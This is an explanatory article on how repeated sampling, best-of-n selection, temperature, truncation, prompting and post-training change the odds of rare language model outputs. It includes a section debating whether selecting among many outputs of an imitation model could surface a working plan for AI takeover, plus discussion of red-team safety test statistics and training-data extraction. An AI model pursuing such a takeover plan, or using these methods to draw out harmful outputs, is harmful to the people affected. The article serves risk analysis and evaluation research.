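# How best-of-n selection, search and deployment volume surface rare language model outputs

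## Sampling, scoring and selecting language model outputs

A large language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by drawing at random from those probabilities. Developers fit it to an enormous body of human writing, so most of its output resembles what people commonly write. It also gives some probability, usually a tiny one, to almost any other string of words, including a correct proof of an open conjecture or a working attack on a piece of software. Whether a particular rare output appears depends on the model, how often people run it and how they choose among the results. Someone who generates a thousand answers and keeps one will see different text from someone who reads only the first answer.

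### From next words to whole outputs

Language models produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. From the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

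In the textbook's example, "the" follows "all" with probability 0.77, so the two-word continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a longer output is likewise the product of each token's probability given everything before it.

The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as an output gets longer. Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to every token of a predictable 100-token answer. The probability of that exact answer is 0.9 to the hundredth power, or about 1 in 37,600. Even a dull paragraph is therefore improbable word for word, and the improbability of an exact string is weak evidence of whether anything like it will appear. The more useful figure is usually the total probability of the *target class*, the set of all outputs that would count as the thing of interest, however worded. If 10,000 different wordings of the answer each have a probability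 of 1 in 37,600, the class has a probability of about 27%. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats a model's chance of success on a benchmark question as the combined probability of every response that passes the check.

A *draw* is one complete output sampled from the model. The *base distribution* is the set of probabilities that the model gives to its possible outputs for one prompt, under fixed sampling settings, before anyone selects among them. (Engineers also use "base model" for a model trained only to imitate text, but a commercial chatbot has a base distribution too.) The definition includes the settings because they can change the probabilities. Under greedy decoding, for example, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time and a second draw adds nothing. The *per-draw probability*, written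 p, is the chance that one draw falls in the target class. A *scorer* is whatever ranks or accepts outputs afterwards, such as a second model, a suite of software tests, a proof checker or a person.

### Why imitation favours typical text

During the first and longest stage of training, the model receives real text and computes probabilities for the next token at each position. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the textbook example, the penalty is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". The program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty.

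The average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If a word follows a certain context nine times in ten, the best probability to give it is 0.9. So most of the probability goes to common continuations and little to unusual ones. Truth and ingenuity lower the penalty only to the extent that they help predict what people wrote.

The same penalty also leads models to give unusual continuations some probability. It grows without limit as the probability of an observed token approaches zero. For a token rated at one in a million, the penalty is 13.8. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes the result as a kind of hedging. Language is too complex for a model to learn exactly which words could never occur in a given place, so the model must give unexpected words some probability everywhere to keep its penalties low on new text. Jurafsky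 and Martin note that plain random sampling picks tokens from the unlikely tail often enough to produce weird sentences. If the tail holds 1% of the probability at each step, about 87% of 200-token outputs will contain at least one token from it.

As Wu and colleagues point out, a softmax over finite scores never returns an exact zero, so an imitator gives a positive probability to every finite output that the generation rules permit. Showing that an output is possible therefore establishes very little, and the argument has to be about how probable it is.

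### Logarithms, nats and KL divergence

Very small probabilities are awkward to handle, and logarithms turn their products into sums. The negative natural logarithm of a probability measures how surprising an outcome is, in units called *nats*. In the continuation "all the", the first word contributes 0.82 nats and the second 0.26, for a total of 1.08. The unsurprising 100-token answer has 0.105 nats per token, or 10.5 in total. An event with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of 4.6 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in a million has 13.8; each tenfold drop in probability adds 2.3. Some writers prefer bits, which count halvings of probability. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

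The entropy of a distribution is the average negative log-probability of its outputs, and it measures how spread out the distribution is. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) exponentiates the average entropy per token to get a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next steps. An average of 0.69 nats per token gives a branching factor of about two.

Selection changes which outputs reach a reader, and *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how large the change is. To calculate it, the logarithm of each outcome's new probability divided by its old one is averaged across outcomes, weighted by the new probabilities. For example, suppose a model asked for a riddle gives a stock riddle 99% of the time and a new one 1% of the time. An editor draws 69 riddles and keeps a new one if there is one. The chance that all 69 are stock riddles is 0.99 to the 69th power, or about one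 half, so selection raises the chance of ending up with a new riddle from 1% to about 50%.

| Outcome | Before selection | After selection | Log-ratio | Log-ratio × new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock riddle | 0.99 | 0.50 | ln(0.50/0.99) = −0.683 | −0.342 |
| New riddle | 0.01 | 0.50 | ln(0.50/0.01) = 3.912 | 1.956 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 1.614 nats |

The divergence is 1.61 nats, or 2.33 bits. It would be zero if the editor had done nothing. If the editor had persisted until a new riddle appeared, the new probabilities would be 0 and 1, and the divergence would be ln(1/0.01), or 4.61 nats, which equals the surprise of the rare outcome. In general, making a class of outputs certain requires a divergence of at least −ln p, where p is the original probability of that class.

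The order of the distributions in a KL divergence matters. Averaging over the old probabilities in the table, with the ratios inverted, gives 0.64 nats instead of 1.61. Training by imitation also reduces a KL divergence, but there the average is weighted by real text and the model's probability is the denominator, so the divergence is large when the model gives very little probability to something that occurs in real text. The divergence also measures only the size of a shift, not its direction. An editor who looked for the one riddle in a hundred that makes no sense would get the same 1.61 nats.

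### Four ways in which rare outputs surface

The simplest way to surface a rare output is to draw more samples, as a user does by asking a chatbot to regenerate its answer. If the per-draw probability p is 1%, a hundred independent draws contain at least one hit about 63% of the time, although p itself stays the same. Wu and colleagues report that one small model solved 12% of a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles at the first attempt, and solved every puzzle at least once when given 2,048 attempts at each. The essayist Gwern (2020) wrote of GPT-3, which OpenAI had just released, that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." One success shows that p is above zero, but a run of failures only suggests that it is small. Gwern's usual response to failure, however, was to improve the prompt or change the settings, which changes the base distribution instead of drawing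 more samples from it.

Generating several outputs requires a way to select among them. Someone who asks an image generator such as Midjourney for four pictures and keeps the best is selecting by eye. *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, an essay on making illustrations with Midjourney, calculates that choosing one picture from four supplies at most two bits of information. It estimates that the five to ten rounds behind one illustration supply under 20 bits, and that the prompt, style settings and some retouching bring the total to under 65. For text, this procedure is usually called best-of-n, which means drawing n outputs and keeping the one the scorer ranks highest. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), this gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n nats from the original model.

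Selection does not always favour unusual outputs. *Rethinking best_of in GPT-3* explains that GPT-3's "best_of" option ranked samples by the model's own probability and returned the most likely one. Drawing more samples with this scorer therefore made the final text more typical. Many users took the option's name to mean the best answer rather than the most probable one.

The figure of 20 bits for ten rounds assumes that each round starts from the previous winner and varies it. Selection then acts on unfinished work, and its effects multiply. If all forty pictures came independently from one prompt, choosing a single winner would supply at most 5.3 bits, the base-2 logarithm of forty. Writers also select from unfinished work. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes a model as a generator of branching stories. Repeated sampling from one passage gives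 many continuations, and the writer keeps one and extends it. If one continuation in four suits the writer, a ten-paragraph story sampled in one go has about a one-in-a-million chance of suiting throughout. A writer who resamples each paragraph until it suits will finish the story after sampling about forty paragraphs on average.

Rare outputs also surface when many people use the same model. Millions of people ask the same chatbot for a bedtime story, and most of them read it and close the window. A few get something very strange or very good, perhaps after several tries and some editing, and post it where others share it. If three million people make one draw each and p is one in a million, about three of them should see the rare output, and the chance that nobody does is only 5%. This calculation is only a first approximation because real users type different prompts and want different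 things, so they sample from many base distributions and apply many scorers.

### The dispute over imitators

These sums bear on a disagreement about whether a system that imitates people can produce dangerously novel solutions. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of one. They also argue that an imitator writing fiction about a superintelligent machine might outline the machine's strategy, but would not include a plan that works in the real world, because human authors cannot write such plans. They do regard systems that developers train to be as competent as possible, such as reinforcement learners planning over the long term, as a serious danger.

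Others argue that likeness to human writing describes only what an imitator usually produces. If a scorer ranks outputs by whether they succeed, regardless of likeness, then with enough samples it can select an output that no reader would have called typical. On this view, the protection holds only when outputs are not selected, and anyone with a good scorer and a large budget can remove it. Cohen and Hutter do not address this case. The six arguments they rebut concern what might go wrong inside the imitator or in what it learns, and none involves choosing among many of its outputs.

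Both sides can accept every formula above, but they disagree about the quantities, chiefly p, the probability that a single draw yields a working dangerous plan. If p is one in a million, a determined group could obtain such a plan by sampling repeatedly, but if it is one in 10^50, no feasible amount of independent sampling would be enough. Much also depends on the scorer. If nobody can write a working plan, it is far from obvious that anybody could pick one out of a million plausible failures, unless checking a plan is much easier than writing one.

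## When a nonzero probability becomes a practical possibility

Because the softmax never returns an exact zero, every permitted string has some minimum probability, but that minimum is far too small to matter in practice. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and its scores at any one step never differ by more than 30. The least likely token then has a probability of at least e^−30 divided by 100,000, or about 10^−18. For a 500-token string made entirely of such tokens, the guaranteed minimum is about 10^−9,000. (Many services also discard the least likely tokens before each draw, which makes some strings strictly impossible.)

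### Every long output is improbable

Ordinary text can also have a tiny probability. If each token of a typical 500-token answer carries one nat of surprise, a round figure, the answer has a probability of e^−500, or about 10^−217. Wu and colleagues measured average entropies of between 0.14 and 0.52 nats per token for nine models answering mathematics questions. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026), which models a text as a tree of nested chunks, predicts about 2.5 nats per token at one setting. The same 500 tokens would have a probability of about 10^−30 at the lowest of these rates and 10^−543 at the highest. Even at the lowest rate, nobody could expect to sample the exact text again.

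The model still produces a text each time, because the number of possible texts is correspondingly large. An average of one nat per token gives a branching factor of 2.72. *LLM Probability Concentration* estimates the effective number of outputs by raising the branching factor to the power of the output's length, which for 500 tokens gives 2.72^500, or about 10^217. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) shows more generally that in a long text sampled from a model, the average surprise per token is very likely to be close to the average entropy of the distributions from which the tokens came. A sampled text is therefore about as improbable as those entropies imply.

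A toy model chooses at each of 500 steps between a usual word, with probability 0.9, and an unusual one. The most probable text has no unusual words and a probability of about 10^−23. Any particular text with fifty unusual words has a probability of only 3 × 10^−71, but there are about 2 × 10^69 such texts. About 95% of outputs contain between 37 and 63 unusual words, and the most probable text almost never appears. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) likewise notes that the most likely string is often outside the "typical set", the set of strings whose average surprise is close to the entropy rate.

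To learn whether a long output was remarkable, a reader therefore has to fix the target class before looking.

### The chance of at least one occurrence

One draw misses the target class with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, N of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one occurrence is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the chance of missing on all N draws is about e^(−Np). The chance of at least one occurrence is therefore about 1 − e^(−Np), which depends only on Np, the average number of occurrences. This chance is about 50% when N is 0.7/p, 63% when N is 1/p, and 95% when N is 3/p. A target class is within *practical reach* here if the available draws make at least one occurrence more likely than not, which means N is at least about 0.7/p.

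In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues checked the formula on text from a model's training data. They gave the open model Pythia 6.9B the start of each of 250 Wikipedia passages and calculated the probability of the exact continuation from the model's token probabilities. They then sampled 1,000 continuations per passage, and the results matched the formula. In another example, the larger Pythia 12B has a 16.2% chance of reproducing a passage. A user would need about six attempts on average to get the passage, and seventeen for a 95% chance of getting it at least once. Greedy decoding never reproduces it, because the correct 37th token of the continuation is only the second most likely.

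The table shows the chance of at least one occurrence for a range of per-draw probabilities.

| p | 1,000 draws | 1 million draws | 1 billion draws | 1 trillion draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 63% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 10^−5 | 1% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 10^−7 | 0.01% | 9.5% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 10^−9 | 1 in 10^6 | 0.1% | 63% | >99.9% |
| 10^−11 | 1 in 10^8 | 1 in 10^5 | 1% | >99.9% |
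| 10^−13 | 1 in 10^10 | 1 in 10^7 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 10^−15 | 1 in 10^12 | 1 in 10^9 | 1 in 10^6 | 0.1% |
| 10^−20 | 1 in 10^17 | 1 in 10^14 | 1 in 10^11 | 1 in 10^8 |

The chance of seeing an output at least once rises from 1% to 99% as the number of draws, N, grows by a factor of about 460. A rough estimate of the output's probability per draw, p, is therefore enough to judge whether it will appear, unless Np is near one. If p is 10^−20, it would take about 190,000 years at a trillion draws a day to reach a 50% chance of seeing the output.

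The formula assumes that the draws are independent and all have the same p. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) relies on similar assumptions when it multiplies the number of queries by a measured failure rate to forecast failures in use, and it calls the result a first-order approximation. The assumption about p can fail badly. Suppose an output has a 50% probability on one prompt in 500 and zero on all the others, so its average probability is 0.1%. A thousand draws on a thousand random prompts have a 63% chance of producing it, but a thousand draws on one random prompt have only a 0.2% chance.

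### What a clean test record leaves open

Testers usually face the reverse problem. They have made m draws without seeing the output and want to know how large p could still be. The standard method is to find the p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^m equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 2.996/m. This is usually rounded to 3/m and called the *rule of three*. After m clean draws, p could still be as high as about 3/m, at 95% confidence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds back to 1934. Doctors use them too, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a recommendation that they report an upper bound for complications that have not yet occurred.

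A thousand clean tests are thus compatible with a p of 0.3%, which would mean three million occurrences in a billion draws, but the true number could also be zero. If a model fails a question 8,192 times in a row, the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues used for mathematics, its chance of success per draw could still be as high as 1 in 2,700.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to safety benchmarks. To rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 clean prompts, meaning prompts that produce no harmful output. Ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, and the public benchmark AdvBench has only 520. Kaur also calculated how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible rates. A clean run of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at a rate of 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 2,000, so it does little to distinguish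 them. For any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds of that rate relative to one half as large.

If a rare output never appears in a sample, plain sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20, as Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. To get reference values for probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through very small models, with one to four layers. They then tried to estimate the same probabilities from only 65,536 runs. The most accurate methods, which beat plain sampling, used importance sampling: they drew inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrected for the bias this introduced. But the targets were single tokens, and Wu and Hilton leave longer behaviours, such as forming and executing a plan,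 to future work.

The rule of three also requires a defined target class. To cover failures that nobody has thought of, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the total probability of all failures not yet seen. Developers keep testing until that bound falls below their chosen limit.

### Exact support and empirical support

Researchers disagree about what it means for a model to be able to do something. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, define a model as having the capacity to answer a question if the correct answer is in its *exact support*, the set of outputs with nonzero probability. Wu and colleagues call a question accessible if the combined probability of its correct responses exceeds a chosen threshold. In their experiments, they count a question as part of a model's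 *empirical support* if at least one of n sampled responses passes the check.

By the exact-support definition, every model can write any particular string of 500 randomly chosen tokens. Even an untrained network that gives each of 100,000 tokens the same probability can do so, because its probability of writing the string is 10^−2,500, which is above zero. By the same reasoning, the untrained network can prove every theorem whose proof fits within its output limit. The definition is therefore too broad to describe an ability.

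The threshold correctly rules out the dice string at any feasible budget. But if applied to single strings, it would also rule out nearly every long answer a model has ever given. A model asked for twenty random digits might give each possible sequence a probability of around 10^−20, yet it writes one of them every time. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by using a combined probability.

A correct proof is in the exact support whether its probability is 10^−5 or 10^−500. This undermines the conclusion that Lv and colleagues draw from their definition about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. They argue that RLHF cannot give a model new reasoning abilities, because the training only reweights existing outputs and a correct path that starts at zero probability stays there. With finite scores, no permitted path starts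 at zero, so the argument rules nothing out. Suppose training raises the probability of a proof from 10^−9 to 10^−2. The proof was in the exact support before and after training, but a user's chance of seeing it at least once in a hundred draws rises from about one in ten million to 63%.

Empirical support reflects that change, but whether an output counts as supported depends on the number of draws. If the proof has a probability of 10^−5, a test with 1,000 draws finds it about 1% of the time, while a test of the same model with a million draws almost always finds it. The result also depends on chance, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. If p is exactly 1/n, two tests of n draws on the same model will give different results about 47% of the time.

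A model can pass some benchmarks without a valid proof, because they check only the final answer. Every answer in the AIME, one of the mathematics contests Wu and colleagues used in their tests, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so 8,192 guesses would almost certainly include the right answer.

Hayes and colleagues address the budget problem by defining a text as extractable only relative to a number of draws and a required chance of at least one success. They don't recommend values for either, because a risk that is acceptable for a stock phrase may be unacceptable for personal information. They suggest, as one option, estimating how many queries an attacker could afford and making sure that extraction would take more.

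### How the target class changes p

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how much the probability of producing memorised text depends on the definition of the target class. They gave Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, 50 tokens of *The Great Gatsby* at a time and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They also calculated a lower bound on the probability of a wider class of continuations, those within five token insertions, deletions or substitutions of the original.

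For 1,606 passages, the probability of the exact text was below the cutoff of 1 in 1,000, but the probability of the wider class was above it. In 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero, which can happen because the sampler kept only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. The probability of the wider class averaged 8.6% across the 1,606 passages and reached 86.3% in one of them. In another, it was 77.7%, and the only difference from the exact text was a space after a dash, which would hardly matter to a publisher worried about copying.

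Wider classes are also harder to measure. A single pass through the model gives the probability of an exact text, but a class that allows just two substitutions in 50 tokens includes more than 10^12 strings, most of them nonsense with almost no probability. Cooper and colleagues estimate that reliably measuring a class with a probability of 0.001 would take about 100,000 draws. Their alternative tracks the 20 most probable partial texts at each step and adds up the probabilities of the close matches it finds. This takes about as much computation as 20 draws, but it can miss matches, so the total is only a lower bound on the class's probability.

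In safety tests, the scoring rule determines which outputs count as failures. Kaur notes that a stricter judge, which also flags borderline answers, will give the same model a higher harm rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports results under three definitions of failure: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus other failures to refuse, and both plus gibberish.

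Looking at the content instead of the wording has a much larger effect. Suppose a user asks for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, and the model writes 200 tokens at half a nat each. Most answers will probably use Euclid's idea of multiplying the known primes together and adding one, because it is in many textbooks. In the table below, the first probability follows from the assumed half a nat per token, and the other two are guesses for illustration.

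| Target class | p | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The exact 200-token text | 4 × 10^−44 | 8 × 10^43 |
| The same steps in the same order, in any words | 0.01 | 299 |
| Any proof that uses Euclid's idea | 0.9 | 2 |

A model's wording can become less predictable while its conclusions become more predictable. Wu and colleagues compared a small model before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After training, its average entropy per token had risen from 0.44 to 0.52 nats, while the entropy of its final answers had fallen from 1.30 to 0.66 nats.

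Widening the class of acceptable outputs helps much less when the idea itself is rare. Suppose a 500-token proof depends on three unlikely decisions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance given that the earlier ones went right. The model then completes the routine work correctly half the time. Counting every possible wording, the probability of such a proof is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 5 × 10^−10. That is about 21 nats of surprise, compared with 500 for one exact text at a nat per token, so nearly all of the text's improbability comes from the choice of words. About six billion draws would give a 95% chance of at least one such proof. If the proof needed ten such decisions, the probability would be 5 × 10^−31, and no feasible number of independent draws would be likely to produce it.

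## How sampling settings, prompts and post-training change what can be drawn

Changing the model, the prompt or the sampling settings alters the per-draw probability p before anyone selects among the outputs, sometimes by a factor of a billion.

### Temperature

Temperature, written T, is a number by which the software divides every logit before it applies the softmax. This has the same effect as raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to one:

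p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Higher temperatures flatten it and lower ones sharpen it. At temperatures near zero, sampling is almost the same as greedy decoding.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001. A temperature of 1.5 raises each probability to the power 2/3, giving 0.9322, 0.2153 and 0.00215, which sum to 1.1496. Dividing by that sum gives the rarest token a probability of 0.00187, about 19 times its original value.

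| Temperature | First token | Second token | Rarest token | Change in rarest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.000000012 | 8,200 times less likely |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.811 | 0.187 | 0.00187 | 19 times likelier |
| 2 | 0.744 | 0.248 | 0.0078 | 78 times likelier |

However, the temperature applies at every step. Suppose a 500-token answer needs the rarest token at one step, and the same token would spoil the answer anywhere else. The chance of avoiding it at the other 499 steps is 95% at a temperature of 1, 39% at 1.5 and 2% at 2. A moderate increase in temperature therefore makes a correct answer more likely, but a larger one loses most of that gain. The chance of getting the whole answer right is 1 in 10,500 at a temperature of 1, 1 in 1,400 at 1.5 and 1 in 6,500 at 2.

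Real vocabularies have much longer tails. If the same 0.0001 is spread over 10,000 tokens, each with a probability of 10^−8, a temperature of 1.5 raises the tail's share to 3.9% per step, because the least likely tokens gain the most. Only about one 500-token answer in 400 million would then avoid the tail. An answer that needs one particular tail token but otherwise avoids the tail becomes about a million times less likely, even though the token itself is 390 times likelier. This calculation overstates the damage where a text can recover from an odd word, but Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) also note in *Artificial Hivemind* that higher temperatures tend to produce incoherent text.

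Temperature also does little when the distribution is extremely sharp. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. For some requests of this kind, the top two logits differed by more than 14 nats, which makes the second option about 1.2 million times less likely than the first. A 70/30 split would then require a temperature near 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and at that setting the second option would still appear only about once in 1,100 calls.

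### Truncation

Truncation discards unlikely tokens before each draw and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *Top-k* keeps the k most likely tokens. *Top-p* keeps tokens from the most likely down until their total probability reaches a set level. *Min-p* keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

The first token in the example has a probability of 0.9, which is below a top-p threshold of 0.95. Adding the second brings the total to 0.9999, so the software keeps both and discards the third. Min-p at 0.1 also discards the third token, because its probability is below the cutoff of 0.09. Top-k at 40 keeps it, since there are only three tokens. If the software applies temperature first, the third token survives top-p at 0.95 only at temperatures above about 3.6.

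If truncation discards a token that an output needs, that output has a probability of zero. The target class can still appear in another wording, as with the *Gatsby* passages. The proof with three 1-in-1,000 decisions had a probability of 5 × 10^−10. If each decision depends on a single token, and more common tokens hold 95% of the probability at that step, top-p at 0.95 reduces the proof's probability to zero. Finding no target outputs in tests with truncation therefore puts no limit on what the same model might produce without it.

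Truncation helps keep text coherent. In the example with 10,000 tail tokens, top-p at 0.95 removes the entire tail even at a temperature of 1.5, so a user can raise the temperature to vary the choice between plausible words without filling the text with nonsense. Truncation suits someone who wants a better or fresher version of an ordinary answer, but it can rule out an answer that depends on a very unlikely word.

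### Prompts as conditioning

Every token's probability is conditional on the prompt, so a new prompt can change p far more than any budget of extra draws could offset. If the prompt contains only the request, the proof above has an even chance of appearing only after about 1.4 billion draws. If the prompt also states the first of the three decisions, p rises a thousandfold. If it states all three, only the routine work remains, and a single draw succeeds half the time.

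Such a hint can raise p by a factor of at most 1/q, where q is the probability that the model would have opened its answer with the hint unprompted, because p without the hint is at least q times p with it. For a 20-token hint at one nat per token, that limit is about 485 million. The person who writes the hint supplies the improbable choice that the model would otherwise have had to sample by chance. If a proof is still unknown, nobody can write the full hint, but suggesting which field to borrow from may still help.

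Small changes to an instruction can also have large effects. When Jang and colleagues changed their request from 70% A and 30% B to 30% A and 70% B, the model's answer moved entirely from A to B. They also found that GPT-4o, asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, gave 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a prompt that asks a model for several responses and a probability for each. The user can also ask only for responses below a chosen probability. Given the story opening "Without a goodbye," one model repeatedly wrote about a woman named Elara who had left her partner. With the new prompt, it also wrote about the last star going out. Across poems, stories and jokes, responses to the new prompt were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as responses to a direct request, measured by how much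 they differed in meaning.

Much of verbalized sampling's gain in diversity may come from asking for several answers at once. In Zhang and colleagues' human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 4, jokes scored 1.83 for diversity with a direct request, 2.93 with a request for a list and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that a plain request for all the answers did better than verbalized sampling. On simple questions with many answers, the plain request brought GPT-4o to 93% coverage within 100 answers, compared with 78% for the original verbalized sampling prompt.

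### How post-training narrows the output

Post-training comes after a model has learned to imitate general text. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Developers then often train the model on preferences between pairs of answers and use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that score well.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters whose developers released every stage. It samples 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, and measures how much the outputs differ in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

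| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On average, the effective number of distinct meanings among 16 outputs fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while the wording often became more varied, as in Wu and colleagues' comparison. Suppressing the Think model's written reasoning made it less accurate but did not restore the variety of its answers.

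Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the narrowing to the people who rate answers. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to prefer the one with the higher probability under a model trained only by imitation. Zhang and colleagues model the reward as an answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its original probability. Training also penalises departures from the original model, with strength β. Among equally good answers, the best policy raises each original probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.5 applied to whole answers. Three equally good answers with original probabilities of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001 would then change as in the first row of the temperature table, and the third would fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 82 million.

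Raters' preferences cannot be the whole explanation for the lost variety, because fine-tuning on example answers can also reduce it and involves no preference ratings. In Zhang and colleagues' test on a 70-billion-parameter model, most of the loss came from this earlier step. The diversity score for poems fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after fine-tuning, then to 10.8% after preference training. With verbalized sampling, the final score was about 30%, so a different prompt could still recover much of the variety.

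Researchers disagree about which training stage reduces diversity the most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning preserves diversity and preference training reduces it, leaving 40% to 79% of questions in one benchmark with answers that all mean the same thing. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the training data. The Think model learned from the answers of only two other models. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered some variety when it trained on a broader mix of data.

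Jang and colleagues found that an earlier Olmo model got worse at matching a requested distribution at every stage of post-training. They measured the error as the share of probability that would have to move for the model's answers to match that distribution. It rose from 0.24 before post-training to 0.32, 0.41 and finally 0.44. Extra training alone does not seem to be the cause. Qwen2.5's error was 0.20 before post-training, 0.17 after a great deal of further training on code and other text, and 0.54 after training on instructions.

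The best-known evidence that a model's responses resemble each other is weaker on this point. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Min-p at a temperature of 2 reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether post-training or the original data causes the similarity.

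Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated responses are too easy a comparison. Among pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, the typical similarity was already about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that min-p is a poor test of whether sampling settings can help, because its developers' own human ratings show no gain in diversity.

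The two groups also disagree about metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new responses from 15 models and found a river in 80.5% of them, but the responses also contained 36 other metaphors, most of them rare. The models could still produce rare metaphors, but mostly when they listed several, and 26 of the 37 metaphors appeared only in such responses. It is unclear whether people would give more varied answers, because neither group had a reliable sample of human answers and the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time.

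Post-training also makes outputs better. The Think model solved 93% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the original model. A judging model chose its stories over the original's more than 97% of the time, although the effective number of distinct stories among 16 had fallen from 6.9 to 2.6. Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the fall in diversity remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

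### Why a thousand draws can hold few distinct candidates

If a model gives idea i a probability of p_i, the expected number of distinct ideas in N draws is the sum of 1 − (1 − p_i)^N over all ideas. Suppose that before post-training a model gives each of 1,000 ideas a probability of 0.1%. A thousand draws then contain about 632 distinct ideas. Suppose that after post-training ten of the ideas have a probability of 9% each and the other 990 share the remaining 10% equally. A thousand draws now contain only about 105 distinct ideas, and it would take about 9,800 draws to see 632.

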